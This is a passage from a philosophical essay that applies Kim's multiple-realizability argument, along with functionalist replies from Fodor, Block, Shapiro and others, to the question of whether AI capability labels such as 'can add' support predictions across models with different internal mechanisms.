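Kim gives that role to the physical realizers of mental states. He relies on two beliefs that most functionalists share: a mental state occurs in a creature exactly when the right physical conditions are present, and regularities among mental states hold because of regularities among their realizers. His example is the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed this law thoroughly in humans, where it holds because of how human brains are wired. Martians, by assumption, have pains but different wiring, so the human results give no reason to expect that the same pattern of pain would make Martians anxious.

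Many functionalists would say that pain is a more abstract property than any of its realizers. On their view, to be in pain is to have some state that does a certain job, such as responding to injury and causing avoidance. Kim answers that this changes only the wording. If exactly three states can do the job, then having some state that does it is the same as having the first, the second or the third. Pain is therefore the disjunction that Fodor had called unfit for laws.

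Block sets this out as a dilemma. By the laws of nature, pain and the disjunction of its possible realizers always occur together. Evidence that objectively supports a prediction about one must therefore support the same prediction about the other, whether or not anyone knows of the connection. So either both are kinds or neither is. If both are, pain can be reduced to a physical kind despite its multiple realization. If neither is, there is no science of pain as such. Kim finds the second option more compelling because he thinks the physical facts determine the mental ones, so if the realizers have too little in common to support laws, pain can't support them either.

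Fodor later objected that jade and pain are different sorts of disjunction. The list of disjuncts for jade is closed, since only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, while the list for pain is open, since pain could have realizers that don't yet exist. Block thinks this difference helps Kim, because an open list is even less likely to project than a closed one.

Block's example of sleeping drugs is closer to capability labels than either jade or pain. A substance counts as sleep-inducing because of what it does, whatever its chemistry. Suppose that only secobarbital and diazepam can cause sleep, and that they do it in different ways. A laboratory tests a batch of sleep-inducing substances and finds that they all cause cancer. If every sample was secobarbital, then on Kim's reasoning the laboratory has no grounds for expecting diazepam to cause cancer, because secobarbital's chemistry caused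 the cancer and diazepam shares only the label.

### The causal version

Kim also has an argument that doesn't depend on which samples someone has examined. It combines the causal individuation of kinds, the principle that things belong to the same scientific kind to the extent that they have similar causal powers, with the principle of causal inheritance. Under causal inheritance, a mental state that occurs through a physical realizer on a given occasion has exactly the causal powers of that realizer. For example, a human pain can do exactly what the brain state that realizes it can do.

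If the realizers of pain have different causal powers, then by causal inheritance so do the pains, and pains with different powers belong to different kinds. Pain therefore divides into as many scientific kinds as it has realizers. Kim argues that rejecting causal inheritance would require believing in powers that appear at the mental level with no physical explanation, which he thinks no serious physicalist would accept. *Emergence Unscathed* rejects his conclusion, and functionalists have several replies to the claim that pain is no more unified than the list of its realizers.

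Kim thinks the two versions are connected because causal powers involve laws and laws are projectible regularities, but he does not work out the connection in detail. The causal version is useful to an evaluator because it applies directly to interventions. A realizer's causal powers include how it responds to damage, so under causal inheritance we should expect that equally accurate networks can react differently to the same intervention, as the clock and pizza networks did.

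### Local theories

Kim proposes to replace general psychology with a separate theory for each type of physical structure, rather than dismiss it as a pseudoscience like astrology. Researchers would first restrict a law such as "pain causes anxiety" to humans. They would then look for the brain state that occurs in humans when, and only when, they are in pain, and use neuroscience to explain why that state leads to anxiety. Kim calls this a local reduction. There could be others for reptiles and Martians, each with its own explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berent Enç defended the same approach with an example from physics. Temperature in a gas is a different mechanical property from temperature in a solid or a plasma, but physicists still explain heat in mechanical terms, one domain at a time.

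On this view, people can keep using the word "pain", because Kim distinguishes concepts from properties. The concept of jade is useful, and people share criteria for applying it, but it does not pick out a single natural property. Similarly, tables exist, though there are no scientific laws about tables as such. A general psychology would be a collection of local psychologies, and Kim advises anyone who uses it to be careful with inductions.

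Local theories may have to cover less than a whole species, because members of one species differ and a single brain changes with age or injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to a whole species because they believe, probably with good reason, that individuals don't differ very much. If individuals did differ greatly, he said, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, although such narrow types might no longer be worth studying. Ronald Endicott objected that types narrow enough to have only one realizer may be too narrow for the result to count as a reduction of types. Putnam and Fodor complained that narrow theories would miss generalizations that hold across species. Elliott Sober replied that science does not always aim for the broadest generalization.

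Evidence from trained networks partly supports both sides. Sun and Toneva found similarity within model families, so a local theory of the Pythia family might cover models of very different sizes. But a theory of which attention heads to replace would have to be much narrower, because those heads vary even with the random seed.

Local theories also require studying the mechanisms. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, recommend studying them too, although they disagree with Kim about kinds. They accept Fodor's view that psychological kinds are real and are not disjunctions of physical ones, but deny that researchers can therefore ignore the brain or the network. They compare the researcher to someone learning the rules of chess by watching. The rules don't depend on what the pieces are made of, but if all the pieces in a row have the same size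 and shape, that is a good clue that they move the same way. If McGrath and Russin are right, an evaluator has reason to look inside a model whether or not she accepts Kim's argument.

### The argument applied to capability labels

Nobody appears to have applied Kim's argument to capability labels in print, though several works come close. Reynolds applies Goodman's riddle to benchmarks, but the rival labels he discusses differ in the tasks they cover, not the mechanisms. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) uses multiple realizability to argue that a language model and a person with the same test results may have reached them by different processes, but this is only the first step of Kim's argument. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) treats general intelligence as a cluster of abilities that causal mechanisms keep together, as reproduction and shared ancestry keep a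 species' traits together. Such kinds can have several realizations, so this approach is closer to Kim's opponents than to Kim.

The application therefore has to be constructed. Take the label "can add", given to every model that scores 90% on sums of two to four digits. An argument modelled on Kim's would run as follows:

1. The label covers models with unlike mechanisms, such as carrying and patchwork.
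2. A model's mechanism fixes how it behaves beyond the test.
3. Evidence about models with one mechanism is no evidence about models with another.
4. The label is equivalent to the disjunction of the mechanisms: a model can add if and only if it carries, or uses a patchwork, or has some other mechanism that earns the score.
5. So finding that some models with the label succeed at a new task gives no reason to expect that the next model with the label will. The label does not project.

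Researchers have tested the claim that labels cover unlike mechanisms mostly on small tasks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that known mechanisms mainly concern narrow behaviours, and that nothing comparable links internal structures to complex capabilities such as reasoning. We therefore do not know how many mechanisms a label like "legal reasoning" covers or how much they differ. AI also has no equivalent of the chemistry that showed jade to be two minerals, so even the well-studied clock and pizza networks might count as one kind or two.

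The claim that mechanism fixes behaviour is easier to accept for a model than for a person. Given a prompt and a way of sampling outputs, a model's weights and architecture determine how likely each answer is. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as He and colleagues' matched pair of networks shows. The argument therefore works only if the mechanisms produce different results on the target, as carrying and patchwork do on eight-digit sums.

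The two remaining premises are the most disputed. Block thinks that even green jadeite gives a little reason to expect green nephrite, which would make the premise about evidence too strong as stated. Functionalists who believe in laws of psychology reject either the equivalence claim or Kim's inference from it. The equivalence does fit how people use capability labels, since a model that passed the test by an entirely new method would also get the label. The list of mechanisms is therefore open, like Fodor's list for pain, and future architectures may add to it.

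If the argument succeeds, it also undermines a common defence of capability labels. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that these labels are justified because they help describe, predict and evaluate what models do, whether or not capabilities are real things inside the models. A label that does not project could still describe results, as "jade" describes stones, but it would be useless for prediction.

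Testing one part of a mixed class and trusting the label for the rest is the practical version of the jade mistake. Reynolds constructs a case in which a law firm uses an AI tool to draft memos that lawyers then review. After review, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses has a substantive defect, compared with 18 of 200 about reasonable notice of dismissal. Both topics belong to "employment law", so a firm that had tested only termination clauses and relied on that label would have expected a defect rate of about 0.5% in the second group, where the actual rate was 9%. This label groups different tasks, not different mechanisms as "can add" does, but the mistake is the same.

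### Forecasts for a mixed population

Suppose many models score 90% on short sums, and each either carries or uses a patchwork. The models that carry get 85% of eight-digit sums right, and the patchwork models get 20%. (These figures are invented and are higher than the earlier estimates for two individual models.) An evaluator picks a model at random without knowing which mechanism it uses. She should forecast 78.5% accuracy on eight-digit sums if nine in ten of the models carry (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 20%), but 39.5% if only three in ten do (0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 20%).

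| Share of high scorers that carry | Forecast for an unknown model | Error if it carries | Error if it is a patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 78.5% | 6.5 points too low | 58.5 points too high |
| Three in ten | 39.5% | 45.5 points too low | 19.5 points too high |

The test score is 90% in both populations, so the evaluator can't use it to choose between the forecasts. She needs to know the mixture, but she may be able to learn it without examining any mechanism. This possibility is the basis of a reply to Kim.

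### The sampling reply

The reply is that a random sample can support predictions about any class, however mixed, because most large samples from a population have nearly the same proportion of any given feature as the population itself. Donald Williams argued in 1947 that this mathematical fact justifies induction in general, adapting reasoning that Bernoulli published in 1713, and David Stove later defended the argument. Campbell and Franklin, in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, call it undoubtedly true, though they acknowledge that few philosophers have accepted it.

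Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, defend a more limited claim. They show that projection is reliable when the sample is random and the relevant features of the objects do not depend on which objects are sampled. They call the second condition domain stability. In their simulations, they repeatedly drew 100 objects from a domain of 10,000 and compared a property's frequency in the sample with its frequency in the domain. The average difference was largest, at just under four percentage points, when half the domain had the property. The objects with the property had nothing else in common, since the computer picked them at random. Thorn and Schurz point out that the result would be the same if someone had chosen them to be as unlike one another as possible.

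If half of all jade were nephrite, the chance that 20 random samples would all be jadeite would be about one in a million. So if millions of samples included no nephrite, either nephrite would have to be extremely rare or the collectors must not have sampled at random. If nephrite were extremely rare, the samples would still strongly support "nearly all jade is green", although nobody would know the colour of nephrite. Kim's example is convincing because we imagine that the collectors went only where there was jadeite.

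The same holds for the adders. An evaluator who draws 100 high scorers at random and gives them eight-digit sums will get an average close to 78.5% or 39.5%, depending on the population, even if she knows nothing about carrying. Test results can also meet Kim's own definition of projectibility, which requires observed cases to raise credence about the next one. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that nine in ten or three in ten of the models carry. Her forecast for a random model's score is then 59%, halfway between 78.5% and 39.5%. She tests one model thoroughly, and it scores 85%. Such models are three times as common in the first population as in the second, so she now gives the first population a probability of three quarters. Her forecast for the next model rises to 68.75%.

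She learned nothing from the model she tested about how well patchwork models add, and her forecast for a model she knew to be a patchwork would still be 20%. But she learned that such models are probably less common than she had thought, which is enough to improve her forecast for a model drawn at random. So the premise that evidence about one mechanism is no evidence about another does not establish that the label fails to project, and the sampling reply defeats that conclusion in its general form.

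It helps much less when someone has to rely on a single model. Suppose a firm picks one model from the population in which nine in ten carry, and gives it a thousand eight-digit sums. The forecast is 785 correct answers, but the firm will get about 850 if its model carries and about 200 if it doesn't. If it had sent each sum to a different model chosen at random, the total would have been close to 785. A larger sample of models would make the average more precise but would not reduce the error for the firm's own model, because that error comes from the difference between the two mechanisms.

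The firm could instead find out which kind of model it has by examining the mechanism or testing the model on some eight-digit sums. If errors on different sums are independent, ten sums would nearly always be enough, because a model that carries has about a 99% chance of getting at least six right, while a patchwork model has less than a 1% chance. The firm would then forecast 85% or 20% and could ignore the average for the mixed class. This applies Kim's local approach to models, and it works here because there are only two mechanisms and each is consistent.

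The reply also requires a random sample of models, which evaluators rarely have. They test the models that developers make available, and many of these share training data or descend from the same earlier model. Asking one model more questions does not help. Reynolds warns that in a study of whether benchmark scores predict performance across systems, the sample size is the number of systems, because hundreds of results from one system only repeat the same benchmark score. How models are classified also matters more when there are only a few independent ones to study. In another simulation by Thorn and Schurz, categories based on natural clusters gave somewhat more accurate projections from small samples than arbitrary categories did, and the advantage disappeared as the samples grew.

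Even a good random sample describes only the population it came from. Suppose the evaluator sampled this year's high scorers when nine in ten carried. Over the next year, developers release many small models trained on short sums like those in the benchmark. These models also score 90%, so only three in ten high scorers now carry. Her forecast of 78.5% is now 39 points too high on average, although the score means what it did before and neither mechanism has got worse. If the developers chose that training because the benchmark had become popular, then measuring the models helped to change the mixture, and domain stability rules out that kind of dependence.

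Some evidence suggests that real populations of models shift in ways that affect prediction. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) of scores on four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models, so a model's result on one benchmark was a good guide to its results on the others. The figure fell to 64% once developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. A relationship estimated from one generation of models had thus weakened by the next, although the analysis covers only scores and cannot show whether the mixture of mechanisms changed. Evaluators can draw a new sample whenever the population changes, but only from models that already exist.

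## Functionalist replies: why varied mechanisms may still support laws

An evaluator can use a random sample to learn about the models that exist when she draws it. To predict models that nobody has built yet, she needs something closer to a law, a regularity that would also hold for new members of the class. Functionalists believe that many sciences have laws about classes whose members work in very different ways, and they have several replies to Kim's claim that such classes are mere disjunctions. A reply that succeeds for a capability label should support a law with more content than "Models that score high on short sums score high on short sums", which is true whatever the mechanisms are but predicts nothing new.

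### Laws about money

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law in economics. As Loewer (2009) states it in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, if two kinds of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable kind until it drops out of circulation. Economists have used it to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large amounts of paper money entered the economy.

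Fodor (1974) points out in *Special Sciences* that some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others a signature on a check. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", and he thinks physics almost certainly has no law about all of them. He thinks economists can still confirm Gresham's law, because their evidence doesn't depend on whether the exchanges have anything physical in common. This contradicts Kim, who holds that evidence about wampum would not be evidence about checks if the two were as different as jadeite and nephrite.

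Fodor does not think every class is a kind. Many things have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about them as a class. He admits that defining kinds by laws is circular, since people who disagree about what the kinds are will also disagree about what the laws are. To show that "can add" is a kind, an evaluator therefore has to find a law about models that can add, because comparing it to "money" is not enough.

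One candidate law is that a model that adds short numbers accurately can also tell a right total from a wrong one. Checking a total is a different task from producing one, but a model that can produce the right total could compare it with the one given, whether it adds by carrying digits or by using a patchwork of heuristics. The law could still fail if models judge a total by whether it looks plausible instead of working it out, so it needs testing.

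Another candidate law is that models that can add four-digit numbers can also add eight-digit ones. The patchwork model is an exception. Fodor thinks the laws of sciences other than basic physics usually have exceptions, because a realizer can occasionally lead to a physical state that doesn't count as the expected effect. A law with a few exceptions is still useful, but in a population where seven in ten high scorers are patchwork models, the exceptions would outnumber the cases that fit.

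Laws of this kind can support predictions that a description of the mechanism would miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that he will dial another 1, because they know what he saw, what he probably believes and what number people call in an emergency. A record of his nerve signals and muscle contractions would describe only one of the many physical ways a person can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and dial.

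Kim asked how such regularities are possible if very different physical processes underlie them. Fodor replied in 1997 that he didn't know: "I don't even know how to think about why." Loewer distinguishes two readings of Fodor's claim that economics and psychology are independent of physics. On the modest reading, physics determines all the laws, but other sciences have their own concepts and evidence. For example, a biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of inheritance without knowing how physics makes them true. On the stronger reading, which Loewer attributes to Fodor, the laws of these sciences are over and above the laws of physics. Loewer finds this view "immensely implausible".

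The modest reading is enough for an evaluator, because it allows her to gather evidence for a regularity among models before anyone has explained it. But it gives her no reason to expect that such a regularity exists.

### Open and closed lists

Fodor's other reply was that jade is a closed disjunction and pain an open one, partly because glass treated until it looked and behaved like jade would not be jade, whereas a creature with silicon parts could really be in pain. Block doubts that jade is a closed disjunction even in this sense. If geologists discovered a new stone with all of jade's superficial properties, people might well accept it as a third type of jade.

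Block's main answer is that an open list is even less likely to project. This is especially serious for capability labels, because if tests of carrying models are poor evidence about patchwork models, they are probably worse evidence about an architecture nobody has invented.

Block also borrows Fodor's example of an old cereal slogan, "What makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions?" One answer is that many champions eat it. Another would describe something in the cereal, such as its vitamins, and would take a nutritionist to discover. Kim thinks the question of what all pains have in common has only the first sort of answer. "They get the sums right" is the same sort of answer to the question of what makes a group of models able to add. To predict the next model's behavior, an evaluator needs the second sort.

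### Whether Kim's conclusion follows

Ron McClamrock argues in *Emergence Unscathed* that Kim's causal argument is invalid. Kim infers that mental states with different realizers belong to different kinds, because each state has the causal powers of its realizer. McClamrock considers this conclusion ambiguous. He accepts that some scientific classification separates states with different realizers, which is all that Kim's premises establish. To show that pain is not a scientific kind, Kim needs the stronger claim that every scientific classification must separate them.

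McClamrock thinks the stronger claim is also false. Astronomers classify orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore their chemical composition and whether anything lives on them. A rocky planet and a gas planet differ in many causal powers, but astronomers can group them together to predict orbits. Similarly, a variable in a running computer program may move from fast memory to disk, sometimes in compressed form. Programmers still treat it as the same variable because it plays the same part in the program.

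The same operation can also do different jobs. McClamrock's example is a processor instruction that stores a value. It may record the carry digit from an addition on one occasion and add a letter to a line of text on another. So an evaluator who has identified a component in a model may still need to know what the rest of the model is doing to say what the component contributes.

McClamrock is willing to concede Kim's point about jade, which he calls a "degenerate case", because there may be no interesting causal classification that includes jadeite and nephrite and nothing else. His argument therefore removes Kim's general obstacle to laws about varied realizers but does not supply any such laws. The classification of orbiting bodies is useful because mass, position and movement are the properties that matter to an orbit. For "can add" to work like "orbiting body", the features that all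 high scorers share would have to determine something further, such as their accuracy on longer sums. The carrying and patchwork models show that a high score on short sums does not determine accuracy on longer ones.

### Shared causal powers

Lenny Clapp argued in 2001 that a disjunctive property can be real if its disjuncts share causal powers. This is a version of the subset view of realization, which Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson also defend. On this view, one property realizes another when the realized property's causal powers are a subset of the realizer's. Towl's *The Subset View of Realization* illustrates this with the traditional example of pain and the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. C-fibre firing has the powers of pain, such as causing a person to wince and pull away. It also has powers that pain lacks, such as sending a current through an electrode. Another creature's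 realizer could have the powers of pain without these additional powers.

The view fits Kim's principle of causal inheritance, because the powers of a particular pain are still powers of its realizer. Kim sometimes added that the pain may have only some of the realizer's powers. The view also explains why pain is more than a name for a list of realizers, since everything on the list can do what pain does.

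The two adders share the power to add short numbers. The carrying model can also add long numbers, with more errors, and can still do sums that need no carrying after its carrying step is damaged. The patchwork model can also recall common sums. On the subset view, the label "can add" picks out the real power they share. But the test already measured that power, so a law with more content would have to connect it with some other power.

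Towl considers this the most serious kind of problem for the subset view. Water dissolves salt by pulling apart its charged sodium and chloride ions, but it dissolves sugar by separating whole molecules. No science has a kind that contains just salt and sugar, and their shared power to dissolve in water is a poor guide to their other powers. Salt water, for example, conducts electricity far better than sugar water. Towl calls such a class a spurious kind. Another of his examples is holly leaves and green glass, which look the same colour but affect light differently.

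Towl proposes that a set of powers defines a genuine property when the powers tend to occur together, so that finding one is evidence of the others. For example, something that looks spherical will probably roll down a slope and leave a round mark in clay. An evaluator can look for such clusters by checking whether models that add well also subtract well, spot wrong totals and set up sums from word problems. The answer can't be assumed, because the two Qwen3 models that Barman and colleagues tested solved word problems almost equally well but differed widely at reusing their own formulas.

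If the powers in a cluster come from different mechanisms, something else has to explain why they occur together. Towl suggests that a common process could explain it. He takes an example from Gene Witmer, the generalization that people write better after brainstorming. Term papers and advertising copy have little in common physically, but each case can support the generalization because the same process produced the improvement. Towl similarly expects neural networks trained on one task with the same input and output machinery to share many powers, even if their internal connections are very different. Molina Marchese (2024) explores the related idea that some disjunctive properties are clusters of this sort and may count as natural kinds.

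This reply would support a law that, among models with a shared training process, those that can add also have the other abilities the process rewarded. The law would cover new models trained in the same way, not just a sample of existing ones. But training rewards right answers on the training examples, whatever mechanism produces them. If those examples were all short sums, the same process could produce both a model that carries and a patchwork model, and the law would not extend to eight-digit sums. It would also not apply to a model from a developer who trains differently.

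### Kinds in scientific models

Daniel Weiskopf defends functional kinds without relying on laws. In 2011, he argued that different mechanisms in different species converge on the same functions, using examples from early vision. He holds that a functional property counts as a kind if it appears in many successful models of cognition, even if no single part of the brain corresponds to it. Its use in explanation and prediction across those models justifies treating it as a kind.

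Capability labels can support some predictions even when the underlying mechanisms differ. Suppose an invoice assistant first reads the figures on an invoice and then adds them. It reads them all correctly 95% of the time and adds correctly 90% of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, and no two errors cancel out, it will get about 85.5% of the totals right (0.95 × 0.90). The calculation uses only the error rate for "adds short numbers", not how the model adds, so the forecast is the same whether the model carries digits or relies on a patchwork of heuristics. This forecast is more informative than "high scorers score high" because it uses a score on one task to predict performance on a larger task that contains it.

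Cameron Buckner replied to Weiskopf in 2015 that a scientific explanation should help people work out what would happen if conditions changed, and that an explanatory model that omits the mechanism gives some wrong predictions or none at all. In the invoice example, the box doesn't show what would happen if the amounts had eight digits, or if engineers compressed the model to save money. The carrying model and the patchwork model would probably respond differently to both changes.

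A defender of Weiskopf could say that the box was meant only for small invoices and an unchanged model. Buckner calls this response parochial, because it would make whether something is a natural kind depend on one researcher's interests. His objection matters little to a firm that only wants to total small invoices, but it is more serious for anyone who treats "can add" as a general fact about a model and expects other people to rely on it for other purposes.

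### Why details can stop mattering

Fodor couldn't say why varied mechanisms would produce the same regularity. In 2000, Robert Batterman proposed that physics already explains some cases. A fluid no longer has separate liquid and vapour states above its critical temperature, which is about 374°C for water and 31°C for carbon dioxide. As either fluid warms toward that temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks according to nearly the same rule, falling by about half whenever the remaining temperature gap falls to an eighth of its size. Some magnets lose their magnetization according to the same rule as they warm. Physicists call this agreement between unlike systems universality.

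Physicists use a method called renormalization to explain why different fluids can behave alike. They start with a detailed description of a system, replace small groups of neighbouring parts with their average, rescale the result, and repeat these steps many times. Most differences between fluids shrink at each step, until their descriptions become the same. This explains why many details are irrelevant. The method also identifies the relevant ones, such as the number of dimensions of the space.

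The explanation applies only to some properties. Water and carbon dioxide share the rule for density but have very different critical temperatures, which physicists have to find separately for each fluid. To explain a law about pain in this way, a functionalist would need a similar argument that the differences between human and octopus neurons don't affect that law. Batterman's examples show that such an argument is possible in principle, but they don't show that it would succeed for pain.

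Addition provides a simple argument of this type. Suppose two models work column by column. One looks up the result for each column in a stored table, and the other counts up from the first digit. If each makes errors as often and as independently as the original carrying model, the earlier calculation applies to both and predicts about 65% accuracy on twelve-column sums. The law is that a model's accuracy on a sum equals its accuracy per column raised to the power of the number of columns. How a model handles a single column affects the forecast only through its error rate, which an evaluator has to measure for each model, as physicists measure critical temperatures.

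Real models may have a similar regularity. Gemini Pro followed the same error curve as other models once its prompt specified a digit-by-digit algorithm, as we would expect if the regularity depends on the general procedure and not on the details of each model. But the column law does not cover the patchwork model, which doesn't compute sums column by column, and we can't tell from a score on short sums whether the law applies.

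### Shapiro's dilemma

An objection that Lawrence Shapiro raised in 2000 also applies well to the column law. If two supposed realizers of a function perform it through the same properties, as the steel and aluminium corkscrews do, the function has only one realizer. If they perform it through different properties, they will share few laws or none, and Shapiro calls the laws that remain "numbingly dull". All mousetraps can catch mice, and both camera eyes and compound eyes enable an animal to see, but these statements add nothing to the definitions of a mousetrap and an eye, just as "high scorers score high" adds nothing to the definition of a high scorer.

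A model that looks up columns and a model that counts seem to fall on the first side of the dilemma. They share an interesting law only because both go column by column and their errors in each column are independent, so for the purposes of that law they are the same. The carrying and patchwork models fall on the second side. They work differently from each other, and the label that covers both supports few laws beyond the test.

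On Shapiro's view, a substantial shared law is a sign of a shared mechanism. McCracken and colleagues reasoned similarly when they took the regularities common to clock and pizza networks as evidence of a single algorithm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from biology, John Bickle's example of how animals turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, but the same chain of molecular signals inside their cells plays a part in this process. By altering one protein in the chain, researchers have bred animals that form short-term memories normally but can't make them last. The regularity holds across species because they share a mechanism at a smaller scale. A regularity among AI models might likewise depend on a shared component, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in three language models.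 The regularity could then fail for a new architecture without that component, even if the new model received the same label.

Mark Couch has used a related argument against particular examples of multiple realization. Human and octopus eyes both focus light on a retina, but their different pigments and ways of focusing lead them to respond to different stimuli and have different reaction times. Couch concludes that their functions are similar but not identical. He adds that when scientists discover a physical difference, they usually look for a difference in function. Likewise, when two models have equal scores but different mechanisms, a good next step for evaluators is to look for tasks on which their results differ.

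Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro's notion of realization is too narrow. It allows a property of an object, such as the corkscrew, to be realized only by other properties of that same object. Gillett says that Fodor and others allow the properties of an object's parts to realize a property of the whole, as the properties of a model's attention heads might realize its ability to complete a sentence. On this notion, a difference in the parts can count as multiple realization even if it doesn't affect what the whole can do. Gillett's reply may rescue the claim that multiple realization is common, but it doesn't make the shared laws any less dull.

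A better answer is that Shapiro's two options leave out the cases in between, where realizers share some relevant properties and differ in others. The clock and pizza networks have enough in common to support a law about how their neurons respond, but they differ enough that cutting the number of circles to three hurt only the example pizza network. The label for what both networks do supports a prediction about how their neurons respond but not one about the effect of cutting circles, whether we call them one realizer or two.

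Gresham's law is hard to fit into the dilemma too. Wampum and checks have little in common physically, yet the law is not a tautology like "money is money." Shapiro could say that their physical differences are irrelevant because the law depends on people accepting both in payment. Fodor could agree, since his point was that economists can ignore the physical differences. They would then disagree mostly about which cases to call multiple realization. An evaluator doesn't have to settle that if she knows which features a law depends on and whether the next model has them.

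### Studying the mechanism anyway

Functionalists have often gone on to conclude from multiple realization that psychologists can ignore the brain, as a programmer can usually ignore the hardware. If this were right, an evaluator who found a law about capability labels could stop examining mechanisms. McGrath and Russin accept that psychological kinds are distinct from physical ones but deny that this conclusion follows.

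Their chess example also shows why the conclusion is tempting. Controlling the centre is good strategy whether the pawns are plastic pieces, icons on a screen or coconuts in the sand. Someone who studies strategy can ignore what the pieces are made of, but only because she already knows the rules. People who evaluate AI models are more like the newcomer who has to infer the rules, because they have no list of the procedures a trained network has learned.

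McGrath and Russin argue that studying one mechanism can reveal much about a function, even if many other mechanisms could perform it, as long as researchers can interpret the one they are studying. They say both sides of an older dispute mistakenly assumed otherwise. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as mere implementations of the symbolic rules that psychologists were already studying, and inferred that the networks had little to teach psychology. Bechtel and Mundale argued that because neuroscience has been very useful in understanding vision, multiple realization must be less common than people thought.

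They also point out that "implementation" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, a description specifies every step in advance, as the rules of chess do, and the physical system carries them out. In the loose sense, the description leaves a lot open, and studying how a system implements it can show that the description needs to change. Psychological terms such as "cognitive control" are usually implemented in the loose sense. So is "legal reasoning", which specifies no procedure. If researchers found that a model answers legal questions by one method when the relevant statute is in the prompt and by another when it isn't, they might replace the label with two narrower ones that support better predictions.

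An evaluator could use the column law in the same way. If she has only a 90% score on short sums, she doesn't know whether to forecast 65% on twelve-column sums or something close to zero. If she finds a step inside the model that carries from one column to the next, and disabling it causes errors only in sums that need a carry, she has a reason to apply the law, even if she doesn't know whether the model adds each column by lookup or by counting.

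## Projectibility in degrees and relative to what is predicted

A capability label can support one prediction and not another, and Block thinks most of the classes scientists study are like this. He therefore thinks Kim and Fodor were both mistaken to ask simply whether pain or thought is a kind. He begins his reply to Kim by asking how varied the realizers of a mental state could be.

### The Disney Principle

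Block's Disney Principle holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but nothing with the structure of a teacup could do either in the real world. The limits are loose for simple functions. An engineer could build a logic gate, which combines two signals into one, from transistors or even from cats, mice and cheese. Thinking probably allows far fewer designs. Block guesses that nothing wholly liquid or gaseous could think, though he calls this a shot in the dark. He also guesses that every thinker may have to work either by explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, or by adjustable connections, like a neural network. Any such limit would make thinkers alike in some respect, so their mechanisms would have more in common than arthritis and lupus do.

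Other similarities come from natural selection, learning and deliberate design. Eyes have evolved more than once. Schoolchildren in each generation reach the same understanding of fractions by different routes. Pens work in many ways, but manufacturers make them all from materials that their ink doesn't dissolve. Block thinks these processes on their own would produce only shallow similarities, and he doubts that there are deep scientific laws of pens.

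The similarities are deeper when natural limits leave few designs that work. Any eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the information the light carries, and few materials are transparent enough. Eyes that evolved separately should therefore share some principles of operation and some properties of their materials. Block expects more similarity in the general design than in the materials, so he still expects multiple realization.

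### Design properties and realization properties

Block calls properties "D properties", or design properties, if selection, learning or design tends to produce them within these limits. Realization properties come from the peculiarities of one realizer.

Block's best example of a design property is a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed about how creatures generalize. Someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit, for instance, will probably try another like it. Shepard mapped the things a creature can perceive into an abstract space, with similar things close together, and found that the tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls exponentially with distance. If the tendency halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter over two units and an eighth over three. The curve fits data on pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed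 that a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and environment. Block therefore expects to find the curve in the next evolved creature anyone tests, and even in a general-purpose AI.

Dentists in the US Air Force discovered one of Block's examples of a realization property during the Second World War. Pilots in unpressurized planes reported pains, and it turned out that they were reliving the pain of old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. The changing pressure had expanded their sinuses and stimulated the lining of the nose. In Block's other example, some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, with the fingers mapped out across the face. The brain areas for the hand and the cheek happen to be next to each other, and signals from the cheek spread into the area that no longer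 receives any from the hand. We have little reason to expect this in a creature with a differently arranged brain, unless we both inherited the trait from a common ancestor.

Kim's argument therefore holds for the hand on the cheek but not for Shepard's curve. Block also doubts that there could be a science of all possible perceivers, which he thinks would require surprisingly strict natural limits. He admits that Shepard's law is unusual in that a theorist could work it out with little experiment. Most findings in psychology can't be worked out that way, so we can't assume that they are design properties too.

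### Kinds by degree

Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and relative to the property being projected. When asked whether a mental property is a kind, Block would almost always answer "Yes and no, to various degrees." For example, perceivers form a good kind for predicting how they will generalize from one fruit to another, but a poor one for predicting where they will feel a touch after losing a hand. Even jade is a kind to a slight degree. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, there are only so many ways to make a stone look like that, and any real resemblance makes another a little more likely. A million green pieces of jadeite therefore give some reason to expect green nephrite, but very little reason to expect a deep chemical similarity.

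This answer separates prediction from causation, which Kim had linked. Manufacturers give most pens a point at one end and ink that flows out of it, so one feature predicts the other, but being a pen doesn't cause either. Similarly, "can add" might be a good predictor of "can subtract" because training usually produces both, but damaging a model's addition might still not damage its subtraction.

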